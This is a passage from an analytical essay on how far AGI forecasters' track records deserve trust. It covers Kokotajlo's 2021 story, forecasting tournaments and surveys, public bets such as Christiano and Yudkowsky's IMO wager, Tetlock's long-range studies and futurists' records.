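He has a point. In 2021 a person could have paid attention to robotics, brain simulation or many other routes to AGI. Choosing language models took judgment, and most people chose wrong. A forecaster who picks the right trend and extrapolates it simply will probably beat one who applies clever mathematics to the wrong trend. But he doesn't address whether that skill, even if real, still gives a forecaster an advantage, which matters to someone deciding whom to believe now. An investor who finds a neglected company, for example, loses that advantage once everyone else has found it too.

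Language models are no longer neglected, and investors have bet enormous sums on whether progress will continue. Someone who simply extends today's trends will reach roughly the same forecast as thousands of other people. If Kokotajlo's skill is extending trends in this way, his AGI date deserves about as much weight as that of any other careful person who follows the field closely.

His advantage would last longer if it lies in noticing what to watch next. The obvious thing to watch now is AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which he has made central to his forecasts. A reader could test whether he has this advantage by finding questions on which he and other well-informed people disagree, and seeing who turns out to be right. The 2021 story can't provide such a test if, as he remembers, well-informed people agreed with it.

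Their agreement also affects how much skill the story shows. Suppose a skilled forecaster had a 30 per cent chance of writing something as accurate, and a member of the general public had a 2 per cent chance. The skilled forecaster would then be 15 times as likely to have written the story. If people inside the leading laboratories had a 25 per cent chance, the ratio would be only 1.2. The story might therefore justify trusting Kokotajlo far more than a newspaper columnist but hardly more than an ordinary researcher at OpenAI.

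This probably gives the insiders' reaction too much weight. They were reading a finished story, and agreeing with a forecast is much easier than producing one. Kokotajlo knew them and was recalling their reactions about four years later. People also say "Great post, super helpful" to be kind. The true ratio is probably between 1.2 and 15, but readers who already follow AI closely should use a figure nearer the bottom of that range when they compare him with their other sources.

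Ruthenis suspected that his own ignorance in 2021 had made the story look more impressive, and Kokotajlo largely agreed. Kokotajlo guessed that two thirds of the reason *AI 2027* seemed ordinary by comparison was how much Ruthenis had learned since, and the other third was that *AI 2027* was more cautious. It had several authors, limited space and more scrutiny, and the team had cut many of its stranger ideas. This matters when judging the newer forecast by the older one, because a team that cuts its strangest predictions will look less bold and may also lose some that would have shown skill.

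### Being wrong for good reasons

Some people who expected slower progress had a good argument at the time. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, which seemed impossible to pay for. They concluded that the trend would have to end by then, and that unless AGI arrived first, progress would stall and investors would pull out.

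The argument failed because the reported rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, was probably too high. Computation was actually doubling about every six to ten months. Over seven years, the reported rate would multiply computation by about 27 million, while doubling every eight months would multiply it by about 1,400. Developers could therefore keep scaling for much longer than the argument allowed. They also got more out of each unit of computation than OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws had implied.

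People who looked back on this later mostly agreed that the argument had been good, but they held that the credit belongs to the people who expected fast progress, because those people were right. They thought it makes no sense to reward others for having clear reasons for a wrong answer.

Denrell leans the other way. He thinks that the people who expected Elvis and the Beatles to fail were probably sensible, given what they could have known, and that someone who predicted unmatched success would have been right without good reason. Lerch and colleagues open their paper with a similar complaint, a 1607 epigram by John Owen about a man whom everyone calls wise because his foolish plan happened to work.

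By Bayes' rule, if an argument was good enough to persuade most skilled forecasters, being persuaded by it is little evidence against anyone's skill. Repeated failures are stronger evidence. Suppose that arguments of this quality lead to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Someone who relies on them will fairly often be wrong on a single forecast, but has only about a 1 in 400 chance of being wrong on five in a row. A person who has been wrong five times in a row, each time because of an argument that seemed excellent, is probably bad at judging arguments.

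The winners deserve more credit if they saw the flaw in the argument, as did anyone who thought that 3.4 months was too short or that developers would find more efficient ways to train models. Anyone who had never heard of the argument, or who expected every trend in AI to continue, was right by luck.

Kokotajlo does not seem to have relied on OpenAI's rate. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 167 times as many as GPT-3's run four years earlier, which implies a doubling roughly every six and a half months. At OpenAI's rate, he would have predicted a run about 100 times larger than he did. He deserves credit for predicting slower growth, though he probably shares it with Cotra, whose work on the growth of training runs he was using at the time.

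## Were people with short AGI timelines better at predicting near-term progress?

A correct near-term forecast is evidence for a short AGI timeline only to the extent that people with long timelines thought the outcome less likely. Suppose Farah expects AGI around 2029 and Gita expects it around 2050, and a reader gives Farah's view a 30 per cent chance of being right and Gita's 70. Both forecast whether AI will pass a difficult exam within two years, and it does. If Farah had said 80 per cent and Gita 40, the pass was twice as likely on Farah's view, and the reader should raise that view's chance from 30 per cent to 46. If Gita had said 75, the pass was only 1.07 times as likely on Farah's view, and the reader should go from 30 per cent to 31.

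Gita could easily have said 75. She might expect AI to pass every exam and still think AGI needs abilities that exams don't measure.

### The sceptics' errors

People who dismissed fast progress have mostly predicted badly, and Kokotajlo sees this as a reason to take short timelines seriously. He told Collier that in more than a decade of following AI he had watched "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". He conceded that some people had been too bullish, including Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic who had expected AGI by now. But he thought they were far outnumbered by people who treated AGI as science fiction for years and now say it might come in the 2030s.

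Kokotajlo named Shane Legg as one of the people who had been most right. In the 2000s, Legg was predicting that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, and he went on to co-found DeepMind. This example is circular because Legg's date hasn't passed, so we can only call him right about AGI if we already believe in short timelines.

Better evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

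| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In this comparison, the experts predicted near-term progress better than the superforecasters on all four, and they also thought AGI was more likely to come soon. They gave a 9 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1 per cent.

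Each of the four results favours the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of two to four. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four result from language models improving faster than expected. The real combined ratio is therefore probably closer to the ratio from a single result.

The experts, who as a group give AGI a 9 per cent chance by 2030, do not have short timelines in Kokotajlo's sense, and they were surprised too. The results are strong evidence against the view that AI would improve slowly, but they don't help a reader choose between Kokotajlo and somebody who expected rapid progress on tests and AGI in 2045.

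Superforecasters have since come to expect fast near-term progress without expecting AGI soon. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Yet the superforecasters' median for AGI was 2047, close to the experts' 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is somewhat lower than top-expert level, and the AGI dates assume that it arrives before 2100. If the superforecasters are right about 2028, the argument from sceptics' errors will favour people who think AGI is two decades away.

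### The tournament's other results

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether accurate short-range forecasters had distinctive views about the long-range future. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.15 to be significant, so a slight relationship could still exist.

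This is weaker evidence against the early forecasters than it looks. The organisers tested beliefs about risk rather than timelines, and a person can expect AGI in 2029 and think it will be safe. The accuracy scores also covered topics as varied as bioweapons and carbon capture, so someone who understood AI but not hydrogen prices would have an unremarkable score.

Experts expected more from the technology in their field than superforecasters did on both the AI and climate questions, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Climate experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Some of the AI experts'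 advantage may therefore have come from ordinary enthusiasm for their own field, during a period when optimistic forecasts about AI happened to be more accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The questions somewhat favored the algorithms, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, if a program with no AGI timeline can match or beat most people on near-term questions by extending a trend, then people can do well on such questions without knowing anything about when AGI will arrive.

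Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This helps to explain the missing correlation. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when nobody could soon show they were wrong.

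A kinder explanation is that someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly once it reaches a certain level has no reason to forecast anything unusual before then. Either way, the worried participants and the others made similar near-term forecasts, so we can't learn much from the near-term results about which group is right about the long term.

### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's forecasters mostly doubted AI progress, to different degrees, whereas nearly everyone in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, expected a great deal of it. AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly recruited through X and its newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and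 more cheaply than human workers, by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. This is a more demanding standard than AGI if it includes physical work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, analysed the answers.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
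| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from the one for Cybench. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date figure for OpenAI's revenue. The three companies' combined revenue was running at about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, and 58 per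 cent of the revenue ranges did.

These respondents underestimated AI revenue, even though Epoch AI thought they were probably more bullish about the near future than almost anyone else in the world. Revenue is the survey's nearest measure of usefulness, and it seems to have grown faster than people with either short or long timelines predicted. That doesn't fit well with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's popular way of reconciling the two camps, which is that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

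Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made somewhat more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The people with longer timelines did very slightly better, but a difference of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

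In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland noted that the median respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 and had been about right on benchmarks. He wrote that, taken naively, this would mean AI was roughly on track for 2030. But respondents who expected it later were about as accurate, so the same reasoning would put AI on track for their dates too.

The survey is seriously limited as a test of timelines because few respondents had long ones. If half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2040, then about four in five of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The result suggests that forecasts for a single year can't distinguish a 2029 timeline from a 2036 one. It provides little evidence about people who expect AGI in 2070, because hardly any of them took part.

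Epoch AI gave a reason why even those people might have done well. Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away, disagrees with Lifland largely about how much benchmarks matter. Someone with Erdil's view can forecast the same scores as Lifland but draw a very different conclusion from them.

The AI Futures Project reported how its own staff placed among 413 ranked forecasters. Kokotajlo came 41st, and his colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th. Lifland kept his name off the leaderboard because he had chosen the scoring method and judged the outcome of each question. Kokotajlo was at a disadvantage because he forecast before December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2 to about 24 per cent. Among the 138 people who forecast before the announcement, he came eighth.

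These are good results for the group. But Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected more progress than occurred, and several people who weren't known for accurate forecasts finished above him.

### Accurate forecasters with longer timelines

Ajeya Cotra finished third. She had also submitted her forecasts before the o3 announcement, about a week earlier. For several years, her timeline had been much longer than Kokotajlo's. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, she, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of the jobs that people could do fully remotely at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

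The gap between third and 41st in one survey with about a dozen questions is mostly noise, and it would be silly to defer to Cotra over Kokotajlo because of it. But her result shows that a person can be among the best at forecasting the next year of AI without having the shortest timeline. It also shows that a forecaster could rank near the top despite large errors. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too bullish on benchmarks and had "completely bombed" the revenue question, where she predicted about $17 billion.

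In 2022, a participant in an online discussion had already made the same observation. They credited staff at the leading AI companies, whose timelines pointed to the late 2020s, with foreseeing the previous two years of progress, but added that Cotra and Christiano had foreseen it too, with timelines of about 30 years. This is a recollection, without quotations or probabilities, and choosing forecasters in hindsight makes them look better, including Cotra and Christiano. It may also be too generous to Christiano, who remembered giving at least a 25 per cent chance to language models scaling as well as they did. But the claim about Cotra is plausible, since Kokotajlo relied on her work on the growth of training runs when he wrote his 2021 story.

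A defender of short timelines can reply that Cotra has been moving towards them. Her 2020 report put the median for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, at about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. Her 2023 answer about remote jobs corresponds to about 2036, though that is a different milestone. Forecasters who weigh their evidence properly shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that Cotra had been reacting too slowly.

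Two revisions are a small sample, though, and Cotra made the first mainly because she had come to think that AI would transform the world once it could automate AI research, which she considered easier than automating science in general. She gave less weight to the fact that benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. A record of near-term forecasts doesn't show whether her argument about what AI would need to do is right.

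The 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* is a better test than the survey because its three participants disagreed so much. Another forecaster later reviewed it and found that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024, though it was unclear whether he had meant his scenario as the most likely outcome or an optimistic one. Progress was substantially faster than in the future Erdil considered typical. The reviewer's own timelines had been a little shorter than Cotra's in 2023, and by the time of the review were about halfway between hers and Kokotajlo's. The reviewer seems about right that events counted strongly against a median of 40 years but did much less to distinguish between medians of 4 and 13 years.

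AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, taking forecasts until January. The questions concern the end of the year, so there are no final scores yet. The forecasts Cotra published that month are an interim guide to how someone with her record did. She expected the three companies' revenue to be running at $110 billion a year by December. By July, Wiblin (2026) judged in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion.

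Cotra also forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the best model completes about half the time. It was around five hours at the time, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

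Her explanation of the mistake had little to do with AGI. She had used a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles twice a year, which came from the trend since 2019. During 2025 it had doubled about every three and a half months. Had she extended that faster trend for another year, she would have got:

5 hours × 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 54 hours

A person with a long timeline could have chosen the faster trend, and a person with a short one could have chosen the slower.

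People who expect AGI sooner don't always predict faster near-term progress. In January Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. By this she meant that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Several other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, including some she considered more bullish about AGI than herself.

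### Agreeing on a test in advance

People who disagree about AGI can avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand on questions whose answers would favour one view over another. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to do this. One group thought there was a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other thought the chance was 0.12 per cent. They looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most.

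Christiano and Yudkowsky had tried something similar in their November 2021 debate. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before AI ends the world. But most of the disagreements they found would be settled too late to matter. One exception was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. AI models reached that standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

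Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) had set out what he would conclude from losing. Yudkowsky had given AI success twice the probability that Christiano had, so success would favor Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of two, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If AI had failed, the ratio in Christiano's favor would have been only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, because both men thought failure likely. One commenter thought even the factor of two was far too strong, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them and that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

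He expected the medal itself to matter more. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which also doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. He would make that change because the medal would be evidence about AI, regardless of who had predicted it. A reader can likewise shorten her timeline because of the result without trusting Yudkowsky any more than before.

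Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The models that won gold in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. He had said beforehand that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his views in the same direction as solving it would, but by less.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were mainly arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful, though their bet is often described as a victory for people who expect AGI soon. Christiano's 8 per cent also compares quite well with other forecasts. It was close to the 8.6 per cent that the tournament's experts gave in 2022, and more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

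In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu responded to a claim that there was more than a 30 per cent chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. They offered bets on seven achievements, including high scores on MMLU and MATH, an Olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably handle dishes. They offered even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, and three to one in their own favour that no more than one would happen by 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December.

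This was a clear failure of near-term forecasting by two people with longer timelines, as Barnett openly acknowledged. He had relied on other people's statements that MATH was difficult. When he finally read the problems, he estimated that about 80 per cent needed only routine methods. He also learned that the previous record of 6.9 per cent, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2.

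But the bet was a poor test of timelines from the start. Several readers pointed out that someone could believe the original 30 per cent claim and still sensibly refuse even odds. When Barnett took the 2030 version, he thought he would more likely than not lose, but the odds were good enough for him to accept. He expected AI to do well on benchmarks long before it changed the economy, so he could lose the bet and still be right about that delay.

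After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that this depended on what the reader meant by AGI. Over two years, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, with a most likely year in the mid-2030s. That was a large change toward the views of people with short timelines. His median was still so late because of possible delays from regulation, war and other setbacks, and the seven achievements on his list had no bearing on how likely those were.

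## Does forecasting skill extend to longer ranges and larger changes?

Forecasters can build a record on next year's benchmarks and revenue in a year or two, but a record of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, and hardly anyone has one. Open Philanthropy made such forecasts when deciding on grants, so Muehlhauser, one of its researchers, looked for evidence of how accurate they usually are. He reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he had learned very little.

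Many of the old forecasts Muehlhauser found were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, someone predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a chess computer. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check. But forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and researchers seldom had forecasts from a simple method to compare theirs with. Even the organisers of the best-known exercises apparently never checked how accurate their forecasts were. Muehlhauser paid for a new study of old forecasts, and it ran into some of the same problems.

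The tournaments that identified the superforecasters provide little evidence of long-range forecasting skill, because most of their questions covered only one to six months, a much shorter range than most AGI timelines cover.

A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a forum post about the review, objected to asking whether long-range forecasting is possible at all, because it obviously is for some questions and not for others. That seems right, so we need to know whether AGI timelines are among the questions that can be forecast at long range.

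### Nuclear weapons and borders

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the superforecasting research, also asked small groups of people in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which he could score by 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting which borders would change.

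Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. For each country on a list of suspects, they gave the probability that it would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also did the same for 40 possible secessions and border changes. The experts had worked or written on the topic, and the rest were highly educated generalists. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

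| Question and range | Formula using the true frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The formula gave every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. No real forecaster could have known that share in advance, so the formula had an advantage. The nuclear experts still beat it easily, even on 25-year forecasts. On average, they gave a 72 per cent chance to the countries that acquired weapons in that time and 9 per cent to those that didn't. The non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent.

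Some people can therefore forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and AI changes fast. All the nuclear successes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. On borders, expertise didn't help even at five years, and everyone's error grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the disagreements at that range were mostly noise. If so, one person's long-range forecast deserves less trust than their short-range forecast, even if they are an expert.

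### Science fiction writers and futurists

Forecasts about technology are closer to AGI in subject. Arb Research graded predictions from the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, nearly all of them about a time at least 30 years away. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded for Arb that the three writers were neither great nor terrible at predicting. Karnofsky published the counts below. He left out ambiguous predictions and near misses when he calculated the share that were correct, and the last column gives the share if those count as wrong.

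| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, without ambiguous | Share right, ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought the novelists' record was fine, because he was asking whether thoughtful people who guess about the distant future are hopeless at it, and except perhaps for Heinlein, they weren't. He argued that people who forecast AI today do far more work than the novelists did, so their forecasts are probably better. He thought even a hit rate of one half would be reason enough to take seriously the idea that AI could transform the world this century.

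This is a reasonable argument for taking the idea seriously, but it provides little evidence about dates, because most of the predictions didn't have any. Only 18 clearly right or wrong predictions were purely about technology, had a definite date and were rated difficult by the graders. The writers got 11 of them right. That is a good rate, but the sample is very small and the difficulty ratings are doubtful, since Clarke was right more often on his difficult predictions (58 per cent) than on his predictions overall.

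Dan Luu, a software engineer, was much harsher. He reviewed predictions by the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list and found many too vague or too distant to score. Of those he could score, he judged 7 per cent correct for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for the consultant Patrick Dixon. He accused Karnofsky of rounding up, arguing that near misses should count as misses and that some of the passages Arb marked as correct were hardly predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. The complaint is fair, but Luu accepted that under stricter rules the novelists would still score well above the futurists he reviewed.

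Luu's strictness also has a drawback. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a forum reply, points out that someone who predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and sees it happen in 2011 is technically wrong, but in a very different way from someone whose event never happens. If a forecaster says 2030 and AGI arrives in 2031, a strict grader would mark her wrong, even though her forecast would have been useful to anyone who planned around it.

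Kurzweil's dates were often wrong by much more than a year. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, which would let people keep postponing death. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, so the event was then 13 years away, further than when he first predicted it.

Kurzweil's 1999 predictions also allow a rare comparison of one person at two ranges, because they covered both 2009 and 2019. Karnofsky reports that true and false predictions were about equally common for 2009, but that false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019. The size of this decline depends on who grades the predictions. Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 for 2009, while one set of graders in *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier review of the same predictions, found 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false, so false ones already outnumbered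 true ones by nearly two to one.

### The same people at both ranges

Kurzweil's case shows how one person's accuracy can fall at longer ranges, but someone deciding whom to trust needs to know whether the people who forecast best at short range also forecast best at long range. There is very little direct evidence on this. Muehlhauser's review contains none. The 2022 tournament compared people's short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, but nobody can score those beliefs yet.

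Tetlock and colleagues come closest to answering this. They think their results suggest that accuracy falls more slowly with range for people who are more accurate at short ranges. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error grew by 0.03 between 5-year and 25-year forecasts, and the non-experts' error grew by 0.05. But this compares two groups on one topic, and they don't report whether the individuals who did best at 5 years also did best at 25.

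The overlap between the questions would make any link between short-range and long-range accuracy look stronger than it is. Someone who in 1997 gave Pakistan a high chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within five years had to give at least as high a chance within 25. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so that one judgement improved the person's scores at all three ranges. Questions about chatbots and AGI don't overlap in this way, so an early forecaster's success with chatbots doesn't automatically make their AGI date right.

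The strength of the link makes a big difference. Suppose we measure a group's accuracy at both ranges in standard deviations, where two standard deviations above average is roughly the top 2 per cent. If the correlation between the two is r, the best guess for someone's long-range accuracy is:

expected long-range accuracy = r × short-range accuracy

If the correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy is 0.2, a person who is two standard deviations above average at short range is expected to be only 0.4 above average at long range. If accuracy follows a bell curve, she is better than about 98 per cent of people at short range, but her expected long-range accuracy is better than that of only about 66 per cent, and she has about a one in three chance of being worse than average. With a correlation of 0.6, her expected long-range accuracy is 1.2 standard deviations above average,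 and the chance that she is worse than average falls to about 7 per cent.

Nobody knows how strongly short-range and long-range skill correlate for AI forecasts. The correlation is probably positive, since habits such as checking past errors and thinking in probabilities should help at any range. But treating an outstanding short-range forecaster as an outstanding long-range one assumes a correlation close to 1, which this research does not support.

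### More transitions in fewer years

Someone who expects AGI around 2030 is now forecasting only a few years ahead, so the evidence about long-range forecasting matters mainly for the later dates in her distribution. But the size of the change she is forecasting can lead her to be wrong at any range.

Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his 2021 story but more technological transitions. The earlier story required three, from text predictors to agents, and the later one requires at least four more, including the intelligence explosion.

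The number of transitions explains little of the difficulty. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of happening on time, the chance of all happening on time would be 51 per cent for three transitions and 41 per cent for four. AGI might also arrive without some of them, just as useful agents arrived without the training on games that Kokotajlo expected. It matters more whether he can be as confident about the later transitions. If each had only a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four happening on time would be 6 per cent.

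He made a similar point to Thane Ruthenis in 2025, saying that *AI 2027* felt more speculative to him than the 2021 story had when he wrote it. The 2021 story extended business-as-usual growth in AI and worked out the effects on society. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years, and then the intelligence explosion starts. He said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 story did in 2025. By his account, the success of the 2021 story is a better reason to trust the first two years of *AI 2027* than the rest.

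A simple example shows why the explosion is hard to forecast. Suppose the speed of AI research takes 12 months to double. Hana thinks each later doubling will take 20 per cent less time than the one before, because faster research produces better AI researchers. Ivan thinks each will take 5 per cent longer, because the remaining problems get harder. Hana expects the second doubling to be complete after about 22 months, and Ivan after about 25. But Hana expects ten doublings to take about four and a half years, and Ivan expects more than twelve and a half. Their near-term forecasts would look almost equally good, even though at least one of them is badly wrong about the later doublings.

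Collier said she was sceptical of forecasts that depart so far from history. Kokotajlo answered that it depends on which trend you extrapolate. Explosive growth looks absurd if you extend the economic growth rate of recent decades, but the growth rate itself has risen over a much longer period, and extending that trend makes further acceleration look normal. He also pointed out that rabbits and grass reproduce in weeks, so physics allows a system to grow that fast.

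He is right that history doesn't determine which line to extend. But Kurzweil also chose lines that curved upwards, and Luu blames this for many of his failures. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year. According to Luu, the real figure in the United States was about 0.2 years, and the growth was slowing. Kurzweil also expected computers to improve at an accelerating rate when engineers already knew that some of the main sources of improvement were about to run out. Luu argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that the mechanism will keep working, and a good record of extending steady trends is weak evidence that they can.

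### Extending a trend and locating AGI on it

A forecaster can get a trend right and still be wrong about what it leads to. Dixon, one of Luu's futurists, correctly predicted that telephone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have lots of them.

AGI forecasts have the same two parts. Suppose, to simplify, that AGI arrives once the largest training run reaches a certain size, C*. If the largest run today is C and training runs grow by g powers of ten a year, then:

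years until AGI = (log₁₀ C* − log₁₀ C) ÷ g

A record of forecasting training runs is good evidence about g but no evidence about C*. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for the largest run of 2024 was within a factor of two. It implied that training runs would double in size about every six and a half months, so an error of a factor of two moves a date by only six and a half months. If he were wrong about C* by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, the date would move by about five and a half years at the same growth rate. The delay would probably be longer, because developers can't keep increasing their spending at that rate forever.

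An error of a factor of 1,000 would not be surprising. Cotra's Bioanchors report spread its probability over about 20 powers of ten, or roughly 5 per cent for each, according to a commenter on *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* who disclosed being married to her. The commenter thought the two best objections to the report both came from looking at current AI systems. The best was that they were close to transforming the world, and the next best was that they probably weren't. People who agree about every trend can still disagree about how close current systems are, and near-term forecasts can't settle that disagreement until AI is much closer to AGI.

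Forecasters can make the problem smaller by tracking something closer to the goal than computation, as Kokotajlo did when he used coding uplift to forecast the Automated Coder. With his threshold of 20 and his five-month doubling time, reaching the milestone takes 21 months. A threshold of 5 would shorten that to 10 months, and a threshold of 100 would lengthen it to 33. A large mistake about the threshold therefore moves the date by only about a year, as long as the doubling continues. But an Automated Coder is not AGI, and the forecast depends heavily on the trend holding at levels of uplift that nobody has observed.

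### Does a good causal model help with both?

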